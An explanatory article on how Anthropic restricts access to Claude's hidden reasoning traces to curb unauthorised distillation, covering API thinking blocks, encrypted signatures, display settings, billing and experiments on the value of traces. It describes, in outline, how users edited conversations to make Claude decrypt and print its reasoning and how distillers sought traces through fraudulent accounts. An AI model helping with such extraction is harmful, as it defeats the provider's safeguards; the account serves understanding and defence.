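# How Anthropic restricts access to Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation

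## Claude's hidden reasoning, distillation and the October 2026 announcement

Claude is a family of large language models from the American company Anthropic. Before answering a hard question, a current Claude model writes out its reasoning, in which it restates the problem, tries approaches and drops the ones that fail. Customers pay for this text but never see it in full. Other AI developers want it because it is useful for training their own models, and during 2026 Anthropic introduced a series of restrictions to stop them from collecting it without permission. The company described these restrictions together on 12 October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The restrictions also affect ordinary customers, because some software built on Claude has to change to keep working.

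### Tokens and reasoning traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. It writes one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. A model that answers at once therefore has to get everything right on the first pass. If it writes down intermediate steps, it can build on them, check them and change course. The full text that a model writes while working towards an answer is its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought.

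Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The working shows that 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21. This working is about as long as the answer, but for a difficult bug or a proof it can be many times longer, with false starts that never reach the final response.

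Even that example is a summary. No setting on current models returns the raw trace. Depending on a display setting, the customer gets either a summary written by a separate model or no readable text. Anthropic bills for every token of the full trace either way. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and summaries began with the Claude 4 models, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a documentation page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to Claude.

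### Distillation, with and without permission

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, a developer collects many prompts, runs the teacher on them and saves what it writes. The developer then adjusts the student so that, given a prompt and the teacher's text up to some point, it assigns a higher probability to the token the teacher wrote next. If x is the prompt and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's text, training lowers the sum over t of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the student assigns. The student learns to write text like the teacher's, including reasoning traces if the saved text contains them.

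This form of distillation requires only the text the teacher produces, not its internal parameters, so anyone who can send a model enough questions can attempt it. The appeal is economic because, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the student gets much of the teacher's capability at a fraction of the cost.

Most distillation is unremarkable. Anthropic's February post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate and widely used method, and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, adds that distillation can adapt a model to a specialised field such as the life sciences. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Google trained Gemma 3, one of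 its smaller models, partly by distillation from a larger teacher model, and that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained compact versions of two other model families, Qwen and Llama, on reasoning traces from its own model R1.

Unlike the distillation Anthropic objects to, these cases were authorised. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to distil Claude without authorisation. The Forum calls unauthorised distillation "adversarial distillation", and Anthropic calls it "illicit distillation" or a "distillation attack". Below, "distiller" means a developer who distils a model without authorisation.

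In its February post, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of together generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. At least two of the campaigns specifically targeted reasoning. DeepSeek had Claude generate step-by-step explanations in bulk, and Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's own reasoning traces. The attribution is Anthropic's own, based on network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies.

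Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that spread their traffic over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. This helps explain why the later measures focus on what an account can get out of Claude rather than relying on bans alone.

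### How reasoning travels through the API

Developers who build products on Claude mostly use it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. How the API handles a conversation is central to what follows, and an example shows this most easily.

Suppose a developer has built a weather assistant. The developer's program sends Anthropic a request with three parts. The system prompt holds standing instructions, such as "Answer briefly and use Celsius." The tools are descriptions of functions that Claude may ask the program to run, in this case one that looks up a city's weather. The messages are the conversation so far, which is one question from a user about the weather in Paris.

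Claude cannot check the weather in Paris itself, so it returns a request to run the lookup. The response may also include a thinking block before that request, which contains Claude's reasoning. The block has a field for readable text, which is empty by default on the newest models. Another field, called the signature, holds the full reasoning trace in encrypted form, which the developer sees as a long string of meaningless characters.

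The program runs the lookup and learns that it is 20°C and sunny. It then sends a second request, which must repeat the system prompt, the tools, the user's question, the thinking block and Claude's request for the lookup, with the result added at the end. Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back in its place in the conversation. Claude continues from there and writes its answer. If the user then asks about tomorrow, a third request repeats all of this and adds the answer and the new question.

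The repetition is there because the interface is "stateless" by default, to use Anthropic's term. The server does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next, so the developer's program has to keep the history. Developers must return Claude's thinking blocks while it is waiting for the result of a tool, but Anthropic only recommends returning them between finished turns. On recent models, the returned blocks from all earlier turns normally stay in the conversation, where they take up space and are billed as input.

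Anthropic wants Claude to have access to its earlier reasoning without letting the customer read it, but the conversation is stored on the customer's computer. Anthropic therefore encrypts the reasoning. As a result, every developer who runs a long task on Claude accumulates a file of complete but encrypted reasoning traces, and anyone who obtains a saved transcript also obtains those traces.

Users send Claude's encrypted reasoning back to Anthropic without being able to read it, but they control when to send it and what to send with it, which turned out to be the weak point. In *Preserved thinking*, a help article for API customers, Anthropic acknowledges that a user who edited the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The user didn't need to break the encryption, because the server decrypted the reasoning as part of normal service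 and the altered conversation led the model to repeat it. Anthropic's main countermeasure, also called preserved thinking, is a set of rules for when a model may use a thinking block returned from an earlier turn. Among other things, the server now checks whether the conversation before the block is still the one that produced it.

### The models at issue

Anthropic sells Claude in tiers. Haiku is the smallest, followed by Sonnet, Opus, and then Fable and Mythos, which are one model in two configurations. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with version 5.1 describes Fable as the version for general use, with additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has a different level of safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it. The number after the name gives the generation, so Opus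 5.5 is newer than Opus 5.

Preserved thinking applies to seven models: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's developer guide lists all seven, but the table in its help article omits Mythos 5.1. Preserved thinking does not apply to earlier models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Among the newest models, encrypted reasoning can generally be passed to a more capable model but not to a less capable one.

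This applies to developers who call the API, either directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. People who use Anthropic's own applications, such as the Claude.ai website or the programming tool Claude Code, don't need to change anything, because those products manage thinking blocks for them.

### The October post and the order of events

Anthropic already had some screening in place before the autumn. Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, launched with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests for a given kind of misuse. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, if a request looked like distillation, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch.

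The post of 12 October set out a broader system, which the Chinese-language news summary by 许 (2026), *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, for the financial site Wallstreetcn, divides into layers. Anthropic controls access to the reasoning through preserved thinking and through limits on which models and accounts can read a given trace. It screens requests with a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits and charges for blocked requests, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. The company claims that the amount of data distillers harvest has fallen by around 90 to 99%. Reuters, in *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the same claim as a number of extracted reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Anthropic bases this estimate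 on what it calls early evidence.

The rules reached customers in stages, and they have changed since the post.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude |
| 31 August | Cut-off: API accounts created from 00:00 UTC on this day count as new |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1; preserved thinking applies to new accounts on Fable 5.1 |
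| About 22 September | Opus 5.5, with the same rule for new accounts |
| About 7 October | Haiku 5.5, which now has the same rule |
| 12 October | Anthropic publishes its account of the measures and their effect |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; preserved thinking applies to every account |

The dates for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 come from Wallstreetcn headlines in Beijing time and could be off by a day. The November date comes from Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

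The cut-off is one day before Fable 5.1's release, so anyone who opened an account to use that model came under the new rule from the start. Anthropic says it began with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. Preserved thinking did not affect developers with older accounts in September or October. They are still exempt on Fable 5.1 and the three 5.5 models, but not on Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

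## Why reasoning traces are valuable training data

A distiller who sends questions to Claude gets only text back, so what the student model can learn depends on what that text contains. A reasoning trace shows how the teacher model reached its result, which a final answer alone does not. Several experiments, including one by Anthropic, have measured how much difference this makes.

### Learning from text alone

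In the classic form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student is trained on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible output. An API normally returns only the tokens the teacher picked, so distillation through an API is supervised training on the teacher's text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice. Training lowers the loss, which is the sum of −log p over the teacher's tokens, where p is the probability the student gives each token. A token with p = 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with p = 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with p = 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the student learns most from tokens to which it gives low probability. With enough text, the distiller loses little by not seeing the teacher's probabilities, because the average loss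 over many sampled responses approaches the loss on those probabilities.

Now suppose the response to a prompt x consists of a reasoning trace r, with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, followed by an answer a. The loss splits into two sums:

L = −Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − Σₜ log p(aₜ | x, r, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

A distiller who has only the answer cannot compute the first sum. The second sum is no longer conditioned on r, so the student has to predict the answer from the question alone.

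### One problem with and without its reasoning

Take the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both?" The answer is 40.

If the distiller saves only the answer, the training example is the question followed by "40". Suppose the student gives that token a probability of 2%, for a loss of about 3.9. Training raises the probability of "40" after this question, but nothing in the example shows why the answer is 40 and not 46, or how to answer a question with a 7 in place of the 5. With enough such pairs, a student may learn the rule, but it would still have to do the whole calculation in the step that produces the first token of its answer.

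A full reasoning trace for the same question might read:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5. Six numbers, the multiples of 15, are on both lists. 33 + 19 − 6 = 46, but that still counts the multiples of 15 once, and the question excludes them. Subtracting them twice gives 33 + 19 − 12 = 40. For the numbers up to 15, the same method gives 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. Listing them gives 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12, which is six numbers, so the method works.

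The student is now trained to predict every token of this text. After "33 + 19 − 12 =", even a weak student might give "40" a probability of 95%, for a loss of 0.05. The difficult part is now split into small steps across the earlier tokens. From these, the student learns to break the question into two counts and an overlap, a method that works for many other questions.

The mistake in this trace is useful too. A textbook solution would leave out the wrong answer, 46, so a student trained on textbook solutions would get few examples of a mistake followed by its correction. This trace includes a plausible result, a reason to doubt it and a correction. It also shows how to test a method on a case small enough to list by hand. The student will make mistakes in its own reasoning, so it needs examples of how to handle them.

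A summary of the trace might read, "The model counted the multiples of 3 and of 5, then removed those divisible by both." This keeps the decomposition but omits the mistake and the check. It also doesn't make clear that the overlap has to be subtracted twice, which was the only tricky part of the problem.

### s1 and DeepSeek-R1

Two projects in early 2025 made the value of reasoning traces widely known. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues built a model called s1 by training an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. On competition mathematics, s1 beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so the usual explanation is that the model had already learned the mathematics it needed in its original training, and the traces taught it to reason at length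 with that knowledge.

DeepSeek worked on a much larger scale, training compact Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 involved reasoning. Its own model R1 produced most of the examples. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well, on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The distilled version of that model solved 72.6% of the problems on the AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, while the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

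Later work by Javaheri and colleagues complicates this. They trained a range of small models on the same mathematics questions, using either distillation or reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in every case but one. Their teachers had at most 14 billion parameters, against 671 billion for R1, which may account for part of the disagreement. Distillation did better on the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. The researchers connect this to the distillation loss, which heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher wrote. The student therefore tries a wider range of solutions, including some bad ones. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, so a competitor that can train a reasoning model by itself still has reason to want traces.

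### Full traces against shorter ones

None of this shows that a student needs the *full* trace. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) ran the most systematic test of this in *Compress-Distill*. They gave questions from mathematics, science, medicine and common-sense reasoning to two openly available teachers and kept about 283,000 correct traces from each. Two other models then rewrote the traces at 9–21% of their original length. The team trained students on the original traces, the shortened traces or the answers alone, using the same questions each time.

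Full traces gave the highest accuracy for every combination of teacher, student and training method. In one typical set of runs, a student with 9 billion parameters got 86.2% of the test questions right after training on full traces. It got 83.0% or 81.5% with rewritten traces, depending on which model rewrote them, and 78.1% with answers alone. The better of the two rewrites kept more than half of full traces' advantage over answers alone, with a small fraction of the text.

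As a partial check on whether the full traces did better merely because they contained more text, the researchers cut them off at the length of the shorter rewrites. Smaller students mostly did worse with the cut-off traces than with the rewritten ones, so the choice of steps matters as well as the number of tokens. The gap was smaller for larger students. The experiment also shows that a lower loss doesn't always mean a better student. One student trained only on answers finished with a lower loss than its counterpart trained on full traces (0.289 against 0.314) but did far worse on the test. A low loss means that a student can predict its training text, which isn't much use if that text leaves out the reasoning.

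The answer to most of these questions was a number or a letter. Distillers of Claude are more interested in long programming tasks, and Anthropic tested one such task.

### Anthropic's comparison on SWE-bench Verified

For its October post, Anthropic trained a pretrained Claude model on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. The model reportedly scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified when it learned from full reasoning traces and 71.8% when it learned from summaries. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and it has to change the code so that hidden automated tests pass.

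The 8.6-point gap amounts to 43 more problems solved out of 500, 402 against 359. Chance in the selection of test tasks is unlikely to explain it. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points, so the gap is about three standard errors. The student trained on summaries failed 44% more tasks, a difference that a coding assistant's customers would notice.

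The gap measures only the advantage of full traces over summaries, not the total benefit of distillation. Measuring the total would require the same student's score without any of Opus 4.8's reasoning, which 许 does not report. If that score were close to 70%, it would mean the student learned almost nothing from the summaries, whereas a score of 20% would mean that summaries alone provided most of the benefit and that hiding the full traces would protect only the rest.

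The teacher, Opus 4.8, scored 88.6% on the same test, which gives a rough ceiling for the students. That score comes from *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*, an article by the software company Faros AI that takes its figures from Anthropic's system card. Assuming Anthropic ran the test the same way each time, the student trained on full traces finished about 8 points below the teacher, and the student trained on summaries about 17 points below. Full traces therefore roughly halved the gap that remained with summaries.

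The result also may not apply to a rival laboratory. The student was a Claude model, so it may have learned Claude's way of reasoning more easily than another company's model would. A real distiller would probably also keep training the student after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues object that a related evaluation in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, too, measured the student immediately after distillation. In their experiments with small models and mathematics problems, subsequent reinforcement learning almost closed the gap between students trained on full traces and students trained on traces that another model had reconstructed from summaries.

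### OpenAI's experiment

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported a similar comparison that did include some reinforcement learning. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two copies of one student learned from this work, one with summaries of the reasoning and the other with the full traces. OpenAI then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning and ran two cybersecurity tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as web browsers. The scores come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

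| Test | Reinforcement learning | Reasoning allowed (weighted tokens) | Summaries (%) | Full traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | About 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | About 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

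The student trained on full traces scored higher on both tests when it could reason at length, and it kept its lead after the extra training. The lead shrank from about 12 points to 8 on SEC-bench Pro and grew from about 6 to 10 on ExploitBench. The student improved at exploiting weaknesses even though the teacher's tasks had been defensive. OpenAI concludes that large amounts of full reasoning can teach skills that go beyond the tasks the reasoning came from.

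With a small allowance, the order reversed, probably because a student trained on long traces writes long traces itself and runs out of room before it reaches an answer. Griot and colleagues saw a similar effect when their students trained on full traces hit the length limit on up to 15% of questions, whereas medium-sized students trained on shortened traces did so on at most 1%. Full traces therefore seem most valuable to a distiller who can let the student write at length, and less valuable to one who wants a cheap, quick model.

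OpenAI's result is hard to reconcile with the smaller study, in which the gap nearly disappeared. The two experiments differ in almost everything that could matter, including model size, subject and the amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's experiment is closer to what a well-funded competitor would do, although OpenAI, like Anthropic, was testing a restriction it had already decided to impose.

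### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

Distillers' requests are another kind of evidence that reasoning traces are valuable. The campaigns that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February did not all have the same target.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic | Attempts to obtain reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions | Yes, by having Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers |
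| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, image understanding | Yes, in a later phase aimed at Claude's own traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and coordination of tools | None mentioned |

"Agentic" tasks here are ones the model carries out over many steps, for example by running programs and reacting to the results.

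DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, at about 1% of the total, and the most clearly directed at reasoning. Its method produced explanations written after the fact, which need not match what Claude had originally written. As the arithmetic example suggests, they could still teach a student to break a problem down, though they would probably contain fewer false starts. The grading requests used Claude to score answers, and a developer can use such scores to guide a student's reinforcement learning. The campaign's 150,000 exchanges were far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but they were 150 times the number of examples used to train s1.

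MiniMax accounted for most of the traffic, but Anthropic does not report that it tried to extract hidden reasoning. In agentic work, much of the method is visible anyway. A log of the files Claude opened, the tests it ran and the changes it made after a failure shows how it broke down the task, checked its work and abandoned some attempts. Anthropic caught this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax valued new data from the strongest model available.

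Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, but it has not published the underlying records. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Distillers seem to have become more interested in protected reasoning since then. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation against the company's models that began in early July and aimed specifically at hidden reasoning. 日本時事新聞 reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests for such reasoning on 24 and 25 July alone. Many of these requests may have failed. OpenAI attributed the core of the operation to people linked to Moonshot, the laboratory that Anthropic had accused of seeking Claude's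 traces.

### How much distillation explains rivals' progress

Distillation almost certainly helps, but how much of Chinese laboratories' progress it explains is far less clear. That share determines what the restrictions could achieve even if they worked perfectly.

American companies and several policy organisations attribute a large share of Chinese laboratories' progress to distillation. Anthropic wrote in February that these laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In October it repeated the claim and added Zhipu to the laboratories it accuses. Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy, argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers distillation one of the things that let China's AI industry follow the leaders even faster.

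After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, it was accused of using American models' outputs. According to Javaheri and colleagues, DeepSeek disputed the accusations, which resurfaced in 2026.

The technical evidence suggests that distillation is one of several factors in a student model's capability. Even a million traces can't do much for a student without a capable base model, and building one takes data, engineering and a great deal of computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an incentive to stress the danger of distillation, says that a student's capability depends partly on the number of outputs the distiller obtains and the computing power available for training. Anthropic itself argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. DeepSeek's published method for R1 relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and the results from Oxford and Tübingen suggest that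 reinforcement learning can achieve a lot without a stronger teacher.

Distillation can still be a large factor even if it is one of several. Anthropic's student model scored within about 8 points of its teacher on a demanding programming test. A laboratory that is months behind may be able to save much of the cost of finding good solutions itself. The accusations also cover uses of Claude that the trace experiments don't measure, such as grading answers and inventing practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

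A proper estimate would require training a rival's model with and without the American data and comparing the results, which only the rivals could do. Anthropic can count the exchanges it detected, but it cannot see how many were used in training or how the model would have scored without them. It also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and cites distillation in arguing for export controls on chips. The public evidence shows that full reasoning traces are worth protecting, but it doesn't support any particular figure for how far rivals would fall behind without them.

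## What API users can still see of Claude's reasoning

No setting on current Claude models returns the raw reasoning trace, but a developer can get a summary of it by adding one field to the request. Without that field, the newest models return an empty thinking block followed by the answer.

### The display setting

A request to Claude can include a `thinking` object, and a field in it called `display` controls how much readable text the thinking blocks contain. Anthropic accepts three values:

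| Value | Reasoning | Progress updates between tool calls | Default on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "omitted" | Empty | Empty | Every model since April 2026, including Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 |
| "summarized" | Summary | Summary | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models |
| "updates" (beta) | Empty | Summary | No model |

To get the summary on Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, a developer adds this to the request:

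```json
"thinking": {"type": "adaptive", "display": "summarized"}
```

"Adaptive" means that the model decides for each request whether to reason first and for how long.

Take the question about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 again. Under "summarized", Opus 5.5 returns a thinking block like this one, shortened here, and then a text block with the answer, 21:

```json
{
  "type": "thinking",
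  "thinking": "Use Euclidean algorithm. 1071 = 2*462 + 147 ...",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

Under "omitted", the answer comes back in the same way, but the thinking block has no readable text:

```json
{
  "type": "thinking",
  "thinking": "",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The second block is complete, though its empty field makes it look broken. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* explains that the signature still holds the reasoning and that the developer should send the block back like any other. The server ignores any text the developer's program writes into the empty field. When a response has no thinking block at all, it is usually because the question was easy enough for the model to answer directly.

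Anthropic says it offers the "omitted" setting for speed. When a program displays a response as it arrives, the server can skip the reasoning text and start sending the answer sooner. The setting doesn't withhold anything from distillers, who can request the summary like any other customer.

### Who writes the summary

The separate model writes the summary quickly enough that it arrives while Claude is still reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't charge for the summary. Claude never receives the summary, only its own decrypted trace, so a mistake in the summary can mislead the developer but not Claude.

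The summary for the divisor question contains nearly all of the working because it was so short. For longer traces, Anthropic says only that summaries preserve the "key ideas". In its guides, it doesn't name the summarising model or say how much the model shortens a trace or how often it makes mistakes. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud, warned that the summariser's instructions could change. Two summaries written months apart could therefore differ even if the underlying reasoning was much the same.

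Summaries from Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models are somewhat more useful than those from newer models because the first few lines are more detailed, which Anthropic says is particularly helpful to developers refining their prompts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, summarises from the first token. Asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable substitute, because newer models may refuse.

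### Progress updates between tool calls

A model working on a long task may call dozens of tools before it answers. If the program shows no reasoning, the person waiting has little idea what is happening. Some models therefore write that person short progress updates about what they have just found and what they will do next.

In Anthropic's example, a developer asks Claude to find out why a login test fails after an hour and fix it. Before editing a file, Claude reports that the program never renews an expired login token and says it is about to add the missing step. This note arrives in its own thinking block, separate from any reasoning.

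Under the "summarized" setting, the API returns both the reasoning and the progress updates as text, so a program can't tell them apart. The "updates" setting, which Anthropic introduced on 1 September 2026, solves this by leaving the reasoning blocks empty. Any thinking block that contains text is then a progress update, and the program can show it as a status line. While the setting is in beta, the developer must send the header `thinking-display-updates-2026-08-18`, or the API rejects the request.

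Developers see only a summary of even these notes, normally a sentence or two, though Anthropic bills for the full note. Fable 5, the later Fable and Mythos models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 can write them. The model writes at most one before each tool call and can skip any of them. It writes fewer in long chains of tool calls and at higher effort (a setting for how much work Claude puts into a response), which is unfortunate because people wait longest for those tasks.

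On Sonnet 5.5, developers can also set the type of thinking to "between_tools", which turns off the reasoning before the first response but keeps the progress updates readable. This setting works only at high effort or below.

### Redacted blocks

When Anthropic's safety systems flag part of Claude's reasoning, the API may return that part as a `redacted_thinking` block, which contains encrypted data and no readable text. According to Anthropic's August 2025 guide, the server decrypts the block when the developer sends it back, so Claude can continue without losing context.

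Users can't read Claude's reasoning in either a redacted block or an empty thinking block, but the two have different causes. A thinking block is empty because of the developer's display setting, and changing that setting restores summaries in later responses. Redaction depends on what the reasoning contained, and no display setting reveals it. The two blocks also have different type names, which causes a common bug. A program that keeps only blocks of type `thinking` silently discards the redacted ones, so Claude lacks part of its own reasoning when a tool result comes back.

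### Paying for text that nobody outside Anthropic sees

Anthropic charges for the number of tokens Claude writes, which can differ from the number shown to the user. In the sample response in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the customer pays for 348 output tokens, 312 for reasoning and about 36 for the answer.

The difference is larger on hard problems. Suppose Fable 5.2 writes a 12,000-token trace and an 800-token answer, and the summary would be 400 tokens. The model has cost $40 per million output tokens since its launch on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

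| | "summarized" | "omitted" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the developer can read | 1,200 | 800 |
| Output tokens billed | 12,800 | 12,800 |
| Cost of the reasoning | $0.480 | $0.480 |
| Cost of the answer | $0.032 | $0.032 |
| Total output cost | $0.512 | $0.512 |

A developer who estimated the bill from the length of the answer would underestimate it by a factor of 16. With the same token counts, the output would cost $0.256 on Opus 5.5, at $20 per million tokens, and $0.64 on Fable 5.1, at $50 per million. If the conversation continues on Fable 5.2, the 12,000 reasoning tokens also count as input, at $8 per million. This adds $0.096 to each later request that includes them, or less with caching, which discounts repeated text.

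Since 27 May 2026, each response has included a count of the reasoning tokens in a field called `thinking_tokens`, which would be 12,000 in this example. The field makes costs much easier to track, but the developer has to trust Anthropic's count because there is no text to check it against.

Hidden reasoning can also use up the whole response, because it counts towards the maximum number of output tokens that developers set for each request. With a limit of 10,000, the request in the example would stop during the reasoning and cost $0.40. Under "omitted", the developer would get nothing readable. They could tell what had happened from the stop reason, "max_tokens", and the count of reasoning tokens, and could then raise the limit or lower the effort.

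### How Anthropic reduced what customers see

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, it made the model's thought process visible "in raw form". One reason it gave was trust, since people who can see how Claude reasons can more easily understand and check its answers. Anthropic launched the feature as a research preview and, according to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cautioned that the visible text might not reflect the model's actual reasoning and could reveal flaws for malicious actors to exploit.

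Anthropic gave API users the full text of Claude's reasoning for only one generation of models. It switched to summaries with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, and put the encrypted trace in the signature. Anthropic wrote at the time that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need summarising and that the rest could appear in full. Its current guide makes no exception for short thought processes, and any text in a thinking block is a summary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued to return full reasoning until Anthropic retired it on 19 February 2026.

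On 16 March 2026, Anthropic added the display field, which let developers leave out the summary of Claude's reasoning. This was optional at first, but "omitted" is the default on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, both released in April, and on every model since. In June, Anthropic stated in the release notes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the raw chain of thought is "never returned".

The May 2025 change matters more than the later one because no setting can undo it. Under the new default, developers can still get the summary by requesting it. But a program written for Opus 4.6 that displays Claude's reasoning will show a blank space after a switch to Opus 5.5, with no error message.

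### Can anyone still get full traces?

For a while, some customers could ask for Claude's full reasoning. In August 2025, Anthropic invited those who needed it from Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. The offer was still in Anthropic's guide that October, and as late as January 2026 AWS told its customers to contact their account team.

The offer no longer appears in Anthropic's main guide to thinking or in its *Extended thinking* guide, which covers the older models the offer applied to. Anthropic may still honour private agreements or make new ones, but there is no public confirmation either way. The word "never" in the Fable 5 notes suggests that any remaining exceptions don't cover the newest models. A company planning a product that depends on full traces from Claude should assume it won't get them.

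### OpenAI and Google

Anthropic adopted this policy later than OpenAI, which has hidden its models' raw reasoning since o1-preview in September 2024. During 2025, OpenAI's API began to offer summaries on request, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning for developers who store conversations themselves. OpenAI's report on the campaign to extract its models' raw reasoning shows that it was still protecting that reasoning in 2026.

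Google's approach was closer to Anthropic's. In early 2025, an experimental Gemini model returned its raw reasoning, which let the s1 team collect its thousand traces. Google replaced the raw text with summaries that May. According to its API documentation from late 2025, developers had to ask for these "thought summaries", and an encrypted "thought signature" carried the reasoning from one request to the next. Both companies, like Anthropic, charged for the full reasoning.

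A developer who needs to read every token of a model's reasoning can run an open model such as DeepSeek's R1 on their own computers, but would give up the capabilities of the leading closed models.

### Finding faults with only a summary

Suppose Claude's repair in the login example doesn't work. The tool calls and their results pass through the developer's own program, so the developer already has a complete record of Claude's actions, including which files it read, what it changed and which tests it ran. The record may not show why Claude chose that repair.

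A summary can often show the broad reason for an error. For example, it might show that Claude assumed the one-hour limit came from the login token, when it actually came from a server setting. The developer would then know to describe the server in the system prompt. Summaries are good for finding faults like this, where the model misread an instruction, lacked a fact or chose the wrong approach. The reasoning token count can also help. If a simple request used 30,000 reasoning tokens, the instructions may be contradictory or the effort setting may be too high.

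Small errors are harder to find. If a model sometimes answered 46 to the earlier question about numbers divisible by 3 or 5, a developer reading summaries like the one shown there might never learn that the model forgot to subtract the overlap a second time. A summary could also leave out a mistake in the middle of a long proof.

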